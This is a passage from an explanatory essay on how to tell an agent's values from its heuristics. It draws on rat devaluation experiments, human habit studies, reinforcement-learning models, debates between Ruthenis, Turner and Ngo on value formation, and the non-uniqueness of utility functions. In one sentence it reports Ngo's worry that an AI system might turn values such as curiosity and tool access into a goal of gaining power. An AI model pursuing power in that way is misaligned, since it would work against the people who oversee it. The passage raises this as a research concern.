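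The proposal mainly changes how we interpret the test. We would still break the connection between coffee and caffeine, but would then record how much it takes to make the person give up coffee. A graded result is probably more realistic for people, but it doesn't show that the distinction is confused, just as dusk doesn't show that the distinction between day and night is confused.

### Rats, levers and spoiled food

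Psychologists have run a strict version of the test on rats since around 1980. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them sick with lithium chloride after they eat it. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever and count the presses without delivering any food, because a rat that pressed and received a nauseating pellet could learn from the pellet to stop. Without food, a rat has reason to press less only if it connects two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are now nasty.

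Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran two experiments of this kind on rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. The rats earned 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses, according to Nelson (2006), who reviews the early work in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. They then pressed less if the food had become aversive. Many psychologists had believed that a reward only ties a response to a stimulus. If that were so, making the food aversive somewhere else should not have changed how much the rats pressed.

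In a 1982 study, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, rewarding every press until some rats had earned 100 rewards and others 500. He then made the food aversive to half of each group and tested all the rats with no food delivered. Among the rats with 100 rewards, those with the aversion pressed significantly less than those without it. Among the rats with 500 rewards, the two halves pressed at similar rates. When Adams let the lever deliver food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others in both groups. So the rats with 500 rewards had learned to dislike the food, but had not used this when they were pressing without it.

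The usual reading is that pressing starts as a goal-directed action, which depends on what the rat expects and wants, and becomes a habit, which the lever and the cage trigger whether or not the rat still wants the food. The rat starts out like the planner among the voles and ends up like one of the other two.

Adams's other experiments count against repetition as the cause of the change. Rats that pressed about 500 times for only 100 rewards pressed less once the food was spoiled if they had trained over two days, but kept pressing if they had trained over ten. Another group earned only 100 rewards by pressing but received hundreds more for free while the lever was withdrawn. They also kept pressing after the food was spoiled. Nelson concludes that exposure to the reward is partly responsible. The reward schedule also matters. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared rats whose rewards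 depended on the number of presses with rats whose rewards became available only after some time had passed, so that faster pressing earned little extra. After the same small number of rewards, only the rats on the timed schedule kept pressing for devalued food.

Later results vary even more. In experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in the 1980s, rats that had learned several responses for several rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) found that even after at least 100 sessions, rats pressing for alcohol pressed less when they had just had some. But the 13 rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) became insensitive to devaluation within six sessions when the arrival of the lever signalled the start of each trial. *Identification of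 an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) found the usual order partly reversed. Devaluation had no clear effect after two or eight sessions of training, a strong one after 16, and none again after extended training. Practice therefore turns actions into habits in some experiments, but not as a general rule.

A second form of the test, like the earthquake, changes what the action leads to but not the food itself. In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets, until each rat had earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each lever. They then supplied sugar solution at random intervals, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less than the other, while the rats with more training didn't distinguish between them.

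An overtrained rat that presses a lever for food it dislikes meets the simple criterion for having an end, because it keeps doing something that no longer serves anything else. But almost nobody says that such a rat values pressing levers. The devaluation test can't settle whether it does, just as removing the hawks couldn't separate the shadow-averse vole from the reflex vole. One way to find out would be to test whether the rat would run a maze to reach a lever, or give up some other food for the chance to press one.

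Brain studies offer some evidence on whether goals and habits depend on the same mechanisms. Damage to the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, impairs rats at tasks that call for a fixed response to a cue, and its outer and inner parts seem to have different functions. In 2025, *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* linked inflammation in the inner part to excessively goal-directed behaviour in rats, and traced the effect to astrocytes, cells that support neurons. If goal-directed control can grow at the expense of habit in this way, the two are at least partly separate in rats, which counts against the idea that a rat's brain uses a single kind of component for everything. But this evidence separates habits from planned actions, and many heuristics are not habits. A rat may also use many rough rules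 when it plans.

### Planning and stored values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from rewards, has a mathematical version of this contrast. A model-based learner keeps a model of what each action leads to and uses it to work out an action's worth when it has to choose. A model-free learner keeps only a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought. This estimate is a heuristic by the definitions used here, though textbooks confusingly call it a value.

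Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and the model-free learner moves its estimate V a tenth of the way towards each reward r it receives:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V).

Starting from 0, the estimate for pressing is almost exactly 1 after 100 pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets nauseating in another cage, so that they are worth −1. The model-based learner looks up what pressing leads to, finds a pellet worth −1, and doesn't press. The model-free learner hasn't pressed since the change, so its estimate is still 1 and it presses. If pressing delivers the nauseating pellets, the estimate falls to 0.8 after the first and below 0 after the seventh. The overtrained rats likewise pressed less only once pressing delivered food again.

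After 500 pellets the model-free estimate is also about 1, so this rule alone can't explain why Adams's two groups differed. In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has both kinds of controller and follows whichever is less uncertain. Early in training, planning makes better use of a few experiences. Later the stored estimates become reliable, while planning is still prone to errors because the brain has to compute several steps ahead. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) instead emphasises the time that planning takes. It applies its model to a simulated rat that must press a lever and then enter a food tray, where the food is worth 1 before poisoning and −1 afterwards.

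Both proposals explain why an agent that can plan would also keep rules that need little computation. They also imply that the same rat may act on a plan today and on a stored estimate next week, so whether its lever pressing is a means or a habit may depend on when it is tested.

### Attempts to create habits in people

The shift from actions to habits has been much harder to produce in humans. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009 in a study of 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. After eating their fill of a snack, people who had trained for one day pressed less for it, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then described five attempts to find the effect, two of which closely copied Tricomi's experiment.

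| Experiment | People | What they worked for | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | avoiding electric shocks | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | 72 | avoiding loud noises | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | 43 | pictures of coins that counted as points | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | about 1,900 or 8,600 key presses |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | about 2,100 or 11,400 key presses |

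In the first experiment, people pressed a left or right pedal to prevent a shock to the corresponding wrist. After the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, people cut their presses for that wrist by 74% on average and for the other by 2%. Longer training didn't significantly change this. The experiment with noises came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most practice didn't differ from those with the least. None of the five experiments showed that extra training made people reliably less sensitive to devaluation.

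People did make some presses for outcomes they no longer wanted, so they may have had habits that didn't grow stronger with training. De Wit and colleagues also suggest that a healthy person in a quiet room can easily override a habit, and that the noisy brain scanner used in Tricomi's study may have made this harder. Three days could also be too short, since people in a diary study took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. The setting may matter too, since a field experiment found that people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room.

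The test also doesn't distinguish a strong habit from poor planning, since either could make someone keep pressing for an unwanted snack. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder do poorly on such tests, and many researchers had attributed this to strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think weak goal-directed control is the better explanation. In one study, the patients' errors correlated with how well they knew what each response led to, but not with how well they knew which response belonged to which signal.

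Research since then has had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone game and found that longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. But the players who engaged most with the game, and so had more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition forms habits.

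Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the other form of the test, changing what the response led to. In their first experiment, 50 students could press a key once a second when a shape was on the screen. They trained for 24 two-minute blocks with one shape and six with another. During training, pressing produced coins 60% of the time and waiting produced nothing. In the test, pressing still produced coins 60% of the time, but waiting produced them 90% of the time, so waiting was the better choice. Pressing fell from about 90% of the available seconds to 38% for the first shape, and from 88% to 36% for the second. Two more experiments also found no effect of the extra training.

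Four times as much practice made no visible difference, although the students kept pressing in over a third of the seconds when they would have done better to wait. Some may not have noticed the change, as their ratings of whether pressing helped varied widely. The experiments suggest that people tend to notice when an experimenter has made their actions pointless. They don't show that people have few habits, and they provide little evidence about heuristics that people follow for years without anyone changing the rewards.

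### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives one result per subject, because a rat that has learned to dislike a food can't go back to its earlier state. Daw and colleagues designed the two-step task to test for planning repeatedly in the same person. Each trial starts with a choice between two options, say left and right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but 30% of the time each leads to the other screen. On either screen the person makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, as *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains, so people have to keep learning.

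The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on yellow against the odds, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because a win followed that choice. A planner reasons that yellow now looks better and that right usually leads there. Suppose the win raises her estimate for yellow from 0.5 to 0.6 while green stays at 0.5. Left is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so she switches to right.

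Switching after such a win therefore looks like a sign of planning, but Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed with simulations that model-free strategies can look model-based under certain conditions. For example, someone could follow the rule "after a win on yellow, choose right; after a win on green, choose left". They would then switch as a planner would, without estimating where left and right lead. The last win serves as a signal for the next choice, just as a drop in brightness serves as the reflex vole's signal to run. A person could learn such a rule from experience, because it tends to work in this task.

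People might also have little reason to plan. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed that planning doesn't improve accuracy in the original version of the task. Practice doesn't seem to shift people from planning to habit in this task either. In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (2019), 33 people trained on the task, and the balance between the two changed little.

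The biggest problem for the theory may be that the two tests don't identify the same thing as a habit. If habits are model-free learning, people who look model-free in the two-step task should keep working for devalued rewards. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies in which people who showed more signs of planning in the two-step task also behaved more flexibly in devaluation tests, but signs of model-free learning were unrelated to flexibility. An exploratory analysis in the 2023 phone study even linked model-free learning, but not planning, to goal-directed behaviour. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) considers whether a habit is instead a sequence of actions that the brain has joined together and runs as a unit. Such a sequence wouldn't need a stored estimate of how rewarding any action is. The evidence that people plan is stronger than the evidence for any particular account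 of what they do when they aren't planning.

An experimenter could expose the rule about wins on yellow by telling people that left and right have swapped destinations. A planner would use the news on the next trial, while someone following the fixed rule would keep choosing right after a win on yellow until that choice had turned out badly, unless he also had a second rule for swaps.

### How far interventions can go

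Changing the circumstances gives information that watching alone can't, because the possible reasons for an action usually occur together in ordinary life, as darkness and danger do in the voles' field. Once the hawks are gone, the planning vole must behave differently from the other two.

Darkness sometimes stops being dangerous without an experimenter's intervention. A hard winter might kill the hawks, for example, but it would probably also leave the voles hungrier. A vole that fed under shadows in spring might have learned that they were safe, or food might have become worth more to it. An experimenter can rule out the second explanation by removing the hawks and keeping the voles as well fed as before. To isolate the effect of the aversion, Adams likewise compared his rats with others that had the same training but no aversion.

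No number of such experiments can determine a whole policy, though. Suppose a vole's situation has 20 features, such as shadow, wind and hunger, each either present or absent. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. If a naturalist tests 1,000 of them, her results are consistent with every combination of feeding and running in the other 1,047,576, and each combination gives a different policy. If a feature can take any value in a range, as seed size can, the number of untested situations is infinite.

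A fourth vole might follow the rule "run from shadows until 406 harmless ones have passed, then feed". It behaves exactly like the planning vole when the hawks leave. She can tell the two apart by combining the earlier changes, removing the hawks and scattering the better food. With food worth 3, the planning vole feeds once its estimate of the chance of a hawk falls below 3 in 103, which happens after 72 harmless shadows, while the fourth vole still waits for 406. But a fifth vole could have an extra rule for better food, and a sixth could have a rule for whatever she tries next.

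A vole that follows rules would need another rule for each new test, whereas a planning vole could use the same few numbers in all of them. After enough tests, that seems a good reason to believe the vole is planning. But this reasoning depends on preferring the explanation that needs fewer special rules, and the experiments alone don't justify that preference.

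## What happens when an agent examines its own heuristics

People can run tests like the naturalist's on themselves. Someone who feels uneasy in dark car parks can ask what the unease is for, conclude that it protects her from robbers, and ignore it in a car park with a guard. This suggests a second way to tell values from heuristics. When people reflect, they use their values to decide which heuristics to revise or drop. Her unease would be a heuristic because she overruled it, and safety would be a value because she used it to decide when to ignore the unease.

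Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) gives the most detailed account of how such reflection might work. It is a theoretical model with no experimental support, and Ruthenis intends it to cover both people and AI systems.

### From many rules to one objective

The model starts with an agent shaped by evolution, by the brain's reward circuits or by the training of a neural network. All of these are greedy, meaning that they only make small changes that raise the agent's reward, U, straight away. The agent already has a world-model, which is a network of variables for things like cats, spiders and other people, linked by cause and effect. It also has a stock of heuristics that together earn a fair amount of reward. A heuristic is a function

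h: Mₛ → Aₛ,

where Mₛ is some part of the world-model and Aₛ is some of the actions open to the agent. A camper, for example, might have a heuristic that checks whether it is night, whether she is in an unfamiliar forest and whether something has just crunched nearby. If so, she turns towards the noise and gets ready to fight.

The camper's heuristic encodes a fact that her world-model doesn't contain, which is that being on guard in such situations has tended to help. She has the heuristic because of that fact, but she notices only sudden alarm. When two heuristics prompt incompatible actions, the outcome depends on how strongly each is active at that moment.

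The agent then acquires general-purpose search, a procedure that uses the world-model to find the actions that would bring the world closest to a given target, such as a dry tent. The world-model may have no variable for U to serve as the target, just as stone-age people had no concept of the genes that evolution was selecting. The search can also use only what is in the world-model, so an agent that acted on search alone would lose what its heuristics had learned, and a greedy process wouldn't make a change that lowered reward. In this model, the heuristics therefore direct the search at first. Pain gives it a target, fear makes it avoid certain plans, and a sudden threat makes the camper jump back whatever she had planned.

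Next, the agent uses the search to work out what its own heuristics do. It tracks when each one becomes active and imagines situations to see how it would respond. It tries to extract a contextual behaviour and a contextual goal from each heuristic. The contextual behaviour is the rule put into words, such as "if something crunches nearby at night in the forest, be on guard". The contextual goal is a variable and a target for it, which in this example are the chance of an ambush and keeping that chance low.

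If the camper knows that she listens for noises, she can pitch her tent away from a waterfall that would drown them out, and she can teach the rule to her child. If she also knows that the goal is to avoid predators, she can invent new rules, such as watching for silent movement in the grass, and ignore the old one in a forest she knows has no predators.

In the last step, which Ruthenis calls value compilation, the agent treats its goals as it treated its heuristics, as clues to something more general. "Avoid ambushes", "run from fights you can't win" and "live where there is plenty of prey" might all point to "stay alive". What happens depends on how the goals are related:

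- If two goals jointly serve a further one, the further one replaces them. A man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows may decide that he really values status, and then happily exchange them for yachts and champagne.
- If two goals have nothing to do with each other, like a taste in fruit and a view on the Oxford comma, the agent keeps both.
- If two goals conflict, the agent trades them off or takes one apart. A smoker who also wants to be healthy may realise that he smokes to relax and to feel cool, and look for a fidget toy that does both.

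Ruthenis gives several reasons why an agent would compile its goals. Scattered goals make it work against itself, checking a long list of rules takes time, and general goals still apply in unfamiliar places. The first reason may be weaker than it sounds, since *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig) finds little evidence that incoherent choices harm people, or that people fail to learn to avoid the harmful ones. The last reason seems the strongest, because someone who has learned the manners of only one country doesn't know how to behave in another.

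If the model is right, the proposed difference between values and heuristics is only relative. An agent uses "avoid ambushes" to revise its rule about crunching noises, and can then revise "avoid ambushes" in light of "stay alive". Ruthenis concludes that even a heuristic for folding blankets should count as a potential value, though a very weak one.

The proposal also has trouble with heuristics that govern reflection itself. Someone may refuse to follow any line of thought that ends in hating her friends, or may stop compiling at some point and accept the resulting inconsistencies. Either heuristic guides revision, so it would count as a value. By the same test, a crude mental block that she has never examined would also count as a value.

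### One rule, four goals

Suppose the camper has only followed her rule in forests with predators, where crunching was the usual warning. At least four readings of the rule fit everything she has done, but they differ on what she should do elsewhere.

| What she takes the rule to be for | Crunching, but no predators live here | Grass moves silently | A wolf in plain view, too strong to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
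| Being on guard after crunching | on guard | no reaction | no reaction |
| Not being taken by surprise | relaxes | on guard | stays, since she has seen it |
| Staying alive | relaxes | on guard | leaves at once |
| Keeping everyone in camp alive | relaxes | on guard | wakes the others first |

The model only partly settles which reading is right. Being on guard nearly always prevents surprise, less often saves a life, and still less often affects how many descendants the camper has. Ruthenis expects the search to find the variable that the heuristic reliably controls, which here is surprise. But compilation then extends the objective from avoiding surprise to avoiding death, and perhaps to preventing other people's deaths, and the original heuristic doesn't determine how far this should go. Ruthenis accepts that several compiled objectives may be consistent with the same heuristics.

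The order of events also affects what an agent concludes from its heuristics. A person might like looking at pictures of spiders, like reading about them, and panic when one is near, with all three heuristics equally strong. In a country with few spiders, she compiles the first two into "I like spiders". When she moves somewhere with many, she may add "but only from a distance" or try to suppress the fear. Had she grown up there with the same three heuristics, she might have concluded that spiders are quite interesting but unpleasant.

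An agent that examines one of its rules doesn't always judge the rule by its purpose. *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) describes how the practice of punishing people to deter wrongdoing can harden into a person's belief that wrongdoers must suffer, even if their suffering prevents no future crime. Another person could start from the same anger at wrongdoing, decide that punishment is only for deterrence, and oppose it wherever it doesn't deter. Punishment is then a value for the first person and a heuristic for the second.

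### Turner's objections

Alex Turner, one of the developers of shard theory, replied to *Value Formation* at length. He liked much of it but disagreed with several of its main steps.

He distrusted its reliance on what a learning process would favour. Ruthenis answered that the argument depends on which small change would help at each stage, and doesn't require training to find the best possible design. Ruthenis also conceded that a collection of heuristics wouldn't want to compile itself, but suggested that greedy learning builds the drive to do so into any sufficiently advanced mind. An agent that explicitly pursued its reward could, given time, build whatever heuristics it needed, so it should do at least as well as an agent made only of heuristics. Training can't build such an agent directly, for the reasons above, but it could approach one by rewarding agents for working out what their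 heuristics are for.

That reply shows why a drive to compile might be useful, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. The words "given time" also matter, because an agent under attack may not have time to construct anything.

Turner also rejected the claim that everything tends towards a single fixed objective. He thinks of a utility function as a yardstick for trade-offs in particular contexts, such as between ice cream and diamonds, and doubts that agents pursue it always and everywhere. If he wants an ice cream within three hours, he doesn't look for the plan most certain to get him one, which might mean paying many friends to buy one from different shops.

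Ruthenis replied that a compiled objective needn't be simple. Ice cream and diamonds could remain separate terms in a weighted sum, and the agent might want no more than 1,000 ice creams. It would then presumably maximise its chance of reaching that limit. In the example with the friends, the search's instructions would include how long to think and how hard to optimise, and an ice cream deserves little thought or optimisation. This answers the example but weakens the original claim somewhat, because an agent whose objective includes a suitable limit on effort for every occasion may behave exactly like Turner's agent with its contextual yardstick.

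A third disagreement was about how strongly heuristics activate. Ruthenis had assumed that a heuristic becomes more active the further its variable is from its target, and had suggested that the agent could settle conflicts by minimising the total activation it expects. Turner called this a bizarre goal and thought the assumption was at best a rough tendency. The earlier supermarket example supports him, because if a liking for sweets is most active when sweets are in sight, an agent that minimised activation would avoid sweets *because* it liked them. Ruthenis replied that the argument doesn't depend on this assumption and requires only that heuristics favour some states of the world over others. That seems right, but it leaves the model without a definite rule for resolving conflicts, and Ruthenis had already admitted to having no general one.

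### Ngo's value systematization

The AI researcher Richard Ngo described a similar process in *Value systematization* (2023). He distinguishes three things:

- Values are concepts that an agent considers desirable in themselves, such as freedom or love.
- Goals are outcomes that instantiate values, such as finding a good partner.
- Strategies are ways of achieving goals, and agents typically discard them when they stop being useful.

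Ngo doesn't think motivations divide cleanly into intrinsic and instrumental ones, and he uses "goals" for those that fall somewhere in between. In his terms, the rule about crunching noises would be a strategy, and avoiding ambushes would probably be a goal.

In value systematization, an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to physicists treating Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. But where a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data, the agent balances it against keeping its existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for welfare. Someone who strongly valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty only matters for its effects, and start lying when it helps.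 Most people care too much about their existing values to go that far, and hardly anyone tries to systematize some preferences, such as their taste in food.

Values can also become narrower. A person may start out caring about friendship in general and end up caring mainly about a few particular friends. Ngo is mainly concerned with AI. He worries that a system that values curiosity and gaining access to more tools might systematise these values into the goal of gaining power.

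Ruthenis had moved away from the 2022 model by the time Ngo's essay appeared, and said so in reply. Ruthenis asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sakes would rewrite itself to value some W that sums them up. The agent might use W as a shortcut, but it would keep checking that W still served X, Y and Z.

Ruthenis now proposed that agents translate their values into more abstract terms because they reason about the world at several levels. If u is a utility function over detailed facts, the utility of an abstract state e is the average utility of the detailed facts that might accompany it:

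u′(e) = E[u(details) | e].

Suppose you care only about whether your grandmother is happy, and count this as 1 if she is and 0 if she isn't. If she has an 80% chance of being happy in a strong economy and a 50% chance in a weak one, a strong economy is worth 0.8 to you and a weak one 0.5. This gives you a reason to want a strong economy, but only for her sake. Ruthenis thinks an ideal agent would never forget that reason, while people who spend years thinking about the economy may come to care about it for itself.

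Ngo replied that the lower level often doesn't survive the change intact. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their theology, that organisms suited their surroundings, and his theory changed what they meant by it. In the same way, a person who values honesty may have no settled view about what counts as a lie until she has a more general account of why lying is wrong. If she keeps her old value unchanged, she keeps its gaps. An agent might therefore want to systematise its values without having a special drive to do so, but only if the gaps bother it.

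### A deontologist with two rules

The dispute became sharper over deontologists, who think that certain acts are right or wrong whatever their consequences. Ngo claimed that someone with two conflicting rules has no procedure for deciding between them until she systematises them. Ruthenis pointed out that deontologists whose rules conflict hesitate but still act, so one can model them as maximising the sum of two utility functions, u₁ + u₂.

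Ngo thought this was simply wrong, because deontologists reject the idea of maximising utility, and their rules often support conflicting lines of reasoning. His example was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many deontologists say you may pull a lever to divert it towards one person, but may not push someone in front of it to stop it. They also say it makes no moral difference whether you use a lever or your hands.

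Ruthenis replied that one can treat a rule as a set of probabilities for actions and convert the probabilities into utilities by taking logarithms, u(a) = ln P(a). Suppose "don't kill" gives pushing a probability of 1% and standing still 99%, while "save lives" gives pushing 95% and standing still 5%. The first rule favours standing still by ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.6, and the second favours pushing by ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, so the summed utilities favour standing still. If "don't kill" instead gave pushing a probability of 10%, its margin would fall to ln(0.90/0.10), about 2.2, and the sum would favour pushing.

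Ngo answered that the conversion only moves the gap elsewhere. The verdict depends on exactly how small the probabilities are, and a person's rules are unlikely to determine this, because they so rarely conflict. The sum also can't allow pulling the lever and forbid pushing if u₁ and u₂ count only killings and lives saved, because the two actions then score the same. A penalty for using one's hands would fit the choices, but the deontologist denies that using one's hands matters.

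Ruthenis seems right that *some* sum fits whatever the deontologist finally does, and Ngo seems right that this sum needn't have existed before she acted. Walasek and Brown (2023) would go further. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, they argue that people have no universal scale on which to compare their values, in which case the 4.6 and the 2.9 would have no common unit.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that a deontologist could also add exceptions to her rules, such as "in this kind of situation, the first rule wins", much as chess players refine their rules with experience. She would have improved her rules by reflecting on them, without arriving at a single objective.

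### Discovering a utility function or choosing one

Does a person who reflects in this way find out what she wanted all along, or does she settle it?

People can be wrong about what their heuristics are for, which supports the view that an agent discovers its values. If the smoker buys his fidget toy and still craves cigarettes, he was wrong about why he smoked, so there was a fact for him to be wrong about. Ruthenis treats many apparent changes of value as learning of this kind. You may think you care about a particular gear in a machine, then realise, when someone asks whether you would mind a replacement, that you only care that some gear moves the piston. Ruthenis would say that you always cared about that but couldn't inspect your values directly. An agent whose heuristics stayed fixed could also undo a bad compilation and start again, so the order of its experiences might not matter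 in the end.

The first argument that the camper chooses her goal comes from her table. When several goals fit all her heuristics, consistency can't select one, just as it can't determine which pizza topping someone should prefer. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* notes that at least six orderings of the toppings would be consistent. In Ngo's account, the agent also trades off simplicity against conservatism, and two people with identical values could do this differently. Turner expects many agents made of shards to end up maximising expected utility. But he thinks they would adopt a utility function as a rule of thumb for making trade-offs, and would reject one whose foreseeable results they disliked.

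In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, tsvibt (2022) hypothesises that people interpret their past behaviour as if a coherent agent had produced it, and then adopt that imaginary agent's goals. For example, someone who has spent years earning money for various purposes might conclude that he wants money, and keep accumulating it with nothing in mind to spend it on. tsvibt acknowledges that such behaviour probably has many other possible explanations.

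In some experiments, people's evaluations shifted to fit their decisions. Simon (2008) describes a study in which people rated the good and bad features of job offers, then rated them again around the time they chose an offer. By then they valued the good features of their favoured offer more and minded its bad ones less, and did the reverse for the other offer. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, ran five experiments with snacks that differed in pleasure and nutrition, and also found that evaluations shifted when people had to choose.

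The prices people will pay provide evidence both that they discover their values and that they make them up. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* discusses an experiment in which random prices based on students' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for a bottle of wine. The same person might value it at $10 or $30 depending on the random price. But the students ranked the goods sensibly relative to one another, so they seem to have discovered the ranking and made up the amounts.

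These experiments all concern fairly minor matters, on which people may have had no firm opinion beforehand, so they are weaker evidence about honesty or friendship. Still, they make it plausible that people who reflect on their heuristics partly discover what they want and partly decide it. A person's heuristics rule out many accounts of what she wants, but where they leave several open, she may have to pick one.

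The camper can then acquire a goal by deciding what her rule was for. If she decides it was for keeping everyone in camp alive, and plans accordingly from then on, she will wake the others when the wolf appears. A naturalist who tested her then would correctly conclude that she has this goal, though she may not have had it a year earlier.

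## How many utility functions fit the same choices

The camper's rule fitted four different goals, so she could adopt any of them without contradicting anything she had done. An observer looking for an agent's utility function has a similar problem, because many functions fit the same choices even if the agent plans perfectly and its aims never change. Some differ only in notation, but others fit every choice the agent has faced so far and still give different predictions for the next one.

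### Changing the zero and the unit

Suppose a utility function u describes an agent's choices. Pick any positive number a and any number b, and replace every utility with

u′ = au + b.

A positive affine transformation replaces each utility u(O) with au(O) + b, where a is positive. The expected utility of a lottery L then becomes p₁(au(O₁) + b) + p₂(au(O₂) + b) + …, which equals a × EU(L) + b because the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which of two numbers is larger, so the agent ranks every lottery as before. With a = 2 and b = 200, the planning vole's utilities of −100 for capture, 0 for going hungry and 1 for being fed become 0, 200 and 202, and its choices stay the same.

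The ratios between differences in utility stay the same whatever a and b are. In Arbital's ice cream example, the step from vanilla to chocolate is always 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla. But there is no fact about how much utility an agent has collected over its life, since we could double the total by doubling u without changing any choices. For the same reason, choices alone can't show that Anna gets more utility from cycling than a friend does.

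This freedom remains even if the observer knows the agent's preference between every pair of lotteries, and real observers know much less. With vanilla's utility set at 5, the ice cream agent's ranking of its three options fits any utility for chocolate between about 7.14 and 10. If the agent also chooses vanilla over a 60% chance of chocolate, the upper limit falls to 8.33. More offers would narrow the range further, but the observer could not learn a or b from any of them.

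### Trading beliefs against utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given. An observer who also has to infer the agent's beliefs can explain the same choices with more utility functions, and these can differ in substance, not just in zero point and unit.

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives the example of two billionaires, April and Autumn, who both give to a malaria charity. Each thinks that funding research on AI alignment has a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected value is 100,000 lives, which is less than the charity can save with the same money. April then raises her estimate of the chance to 10%. Autumn keeps her estimate, but moral arguments about the distant future persuade her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now value the research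 at 1 billion lives and start to fund it, though April changed a belief and Autumn changed a value.

A change in utilities can exactly offset a change in probabilities. If the world may be in one of several states, we can multiply the probability of one state by a positive number c and divide the utility of every outcome in that state by c. Each probability times its utility stays the same. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so we divide them all by their total. This divides every option's expected utility by the same number, so the ranking of the options doesn't change.

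A nervous vole might think hawks far more common than the planning vole does, but mind capture only a tenth as much. Multiplying the planning vole's 0.05 chance of a hawk by 10 gives 0.5, and adding the 0.95 for no hawk gives 1.45, so the nervous vole's chance of a hawk is 0.5/1.45, or about 34%. Feeding under a shadow is worth about −2.8 to it, which is the planning vole's −4.05 divided by 1.45, so both voles run.

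An investor, Bart, might buy bonds because losing money would hurt him badly, or because he grew up during a crash and overestimates the chance of another. Suppose he thinks a share is equally likely to gain or lose $20, and he is indifferent about buying it. Someone who put the chance of a gain at 60% would also be indifferent if a dollar mattered 1.5 times as much to her when the share lost money as when it gained, because 0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 20 × 1.5. Professional traders often use this equivalence to simplify the mathematics, pricing financial products as if losses were more likely than they really are.

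New evidence can distinguish some of these pairs. In the discussion of April and Autumn, one participant considers an entrepreneur who finds it comforting to think of a 10% chance of $9 billion as a 90% chance of $1 billion. Suppose she gets evidence that is twice as likely if her company will succeed. The 10% should rise to about 18%, and the expected profit from $0.9 billion to about $1.64 billion. But the 90% only rises to about 95%, and she would need a probability of 164% to get the correct expected profit. New evidence could also lead April and Autumn to make different choices. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the research will work raises April's valuation to about 9.2 billion lives and Autumn's to about 100 billion. April would then choose a rival project worth 50 billion lives, but Autumn would not.

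The two voles' choices would not diverge in this way. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies both voles' odds of a hawk by the same factor, so one vole's odds stay 10 times the other's however much evidence they see. The entrepreneur and the donors changed the value of only one option, whereas an exact trade rescales the value of every option in a state.

An experimenter could tell the voles apart only by producing the same outcome in a different state. She could set a trap that catches a vole 5% of the time when it feeds, and let both voles learn the odds. If each vole minds the trap as much as a hawk, the planning vole refuses the food because feeding is again worth −4.05 to it. The nervous vole eats, because feeding is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45 to it. The assumption that the trap is as bad as a hawk seems reasonable for a vole, but the choices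 under shadows don't establish it.

### Moving rewards along a path

Three rooms, A, B and C, are in a row. Entering C gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent in A does best to walk to B and then to C, for a discounted return of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

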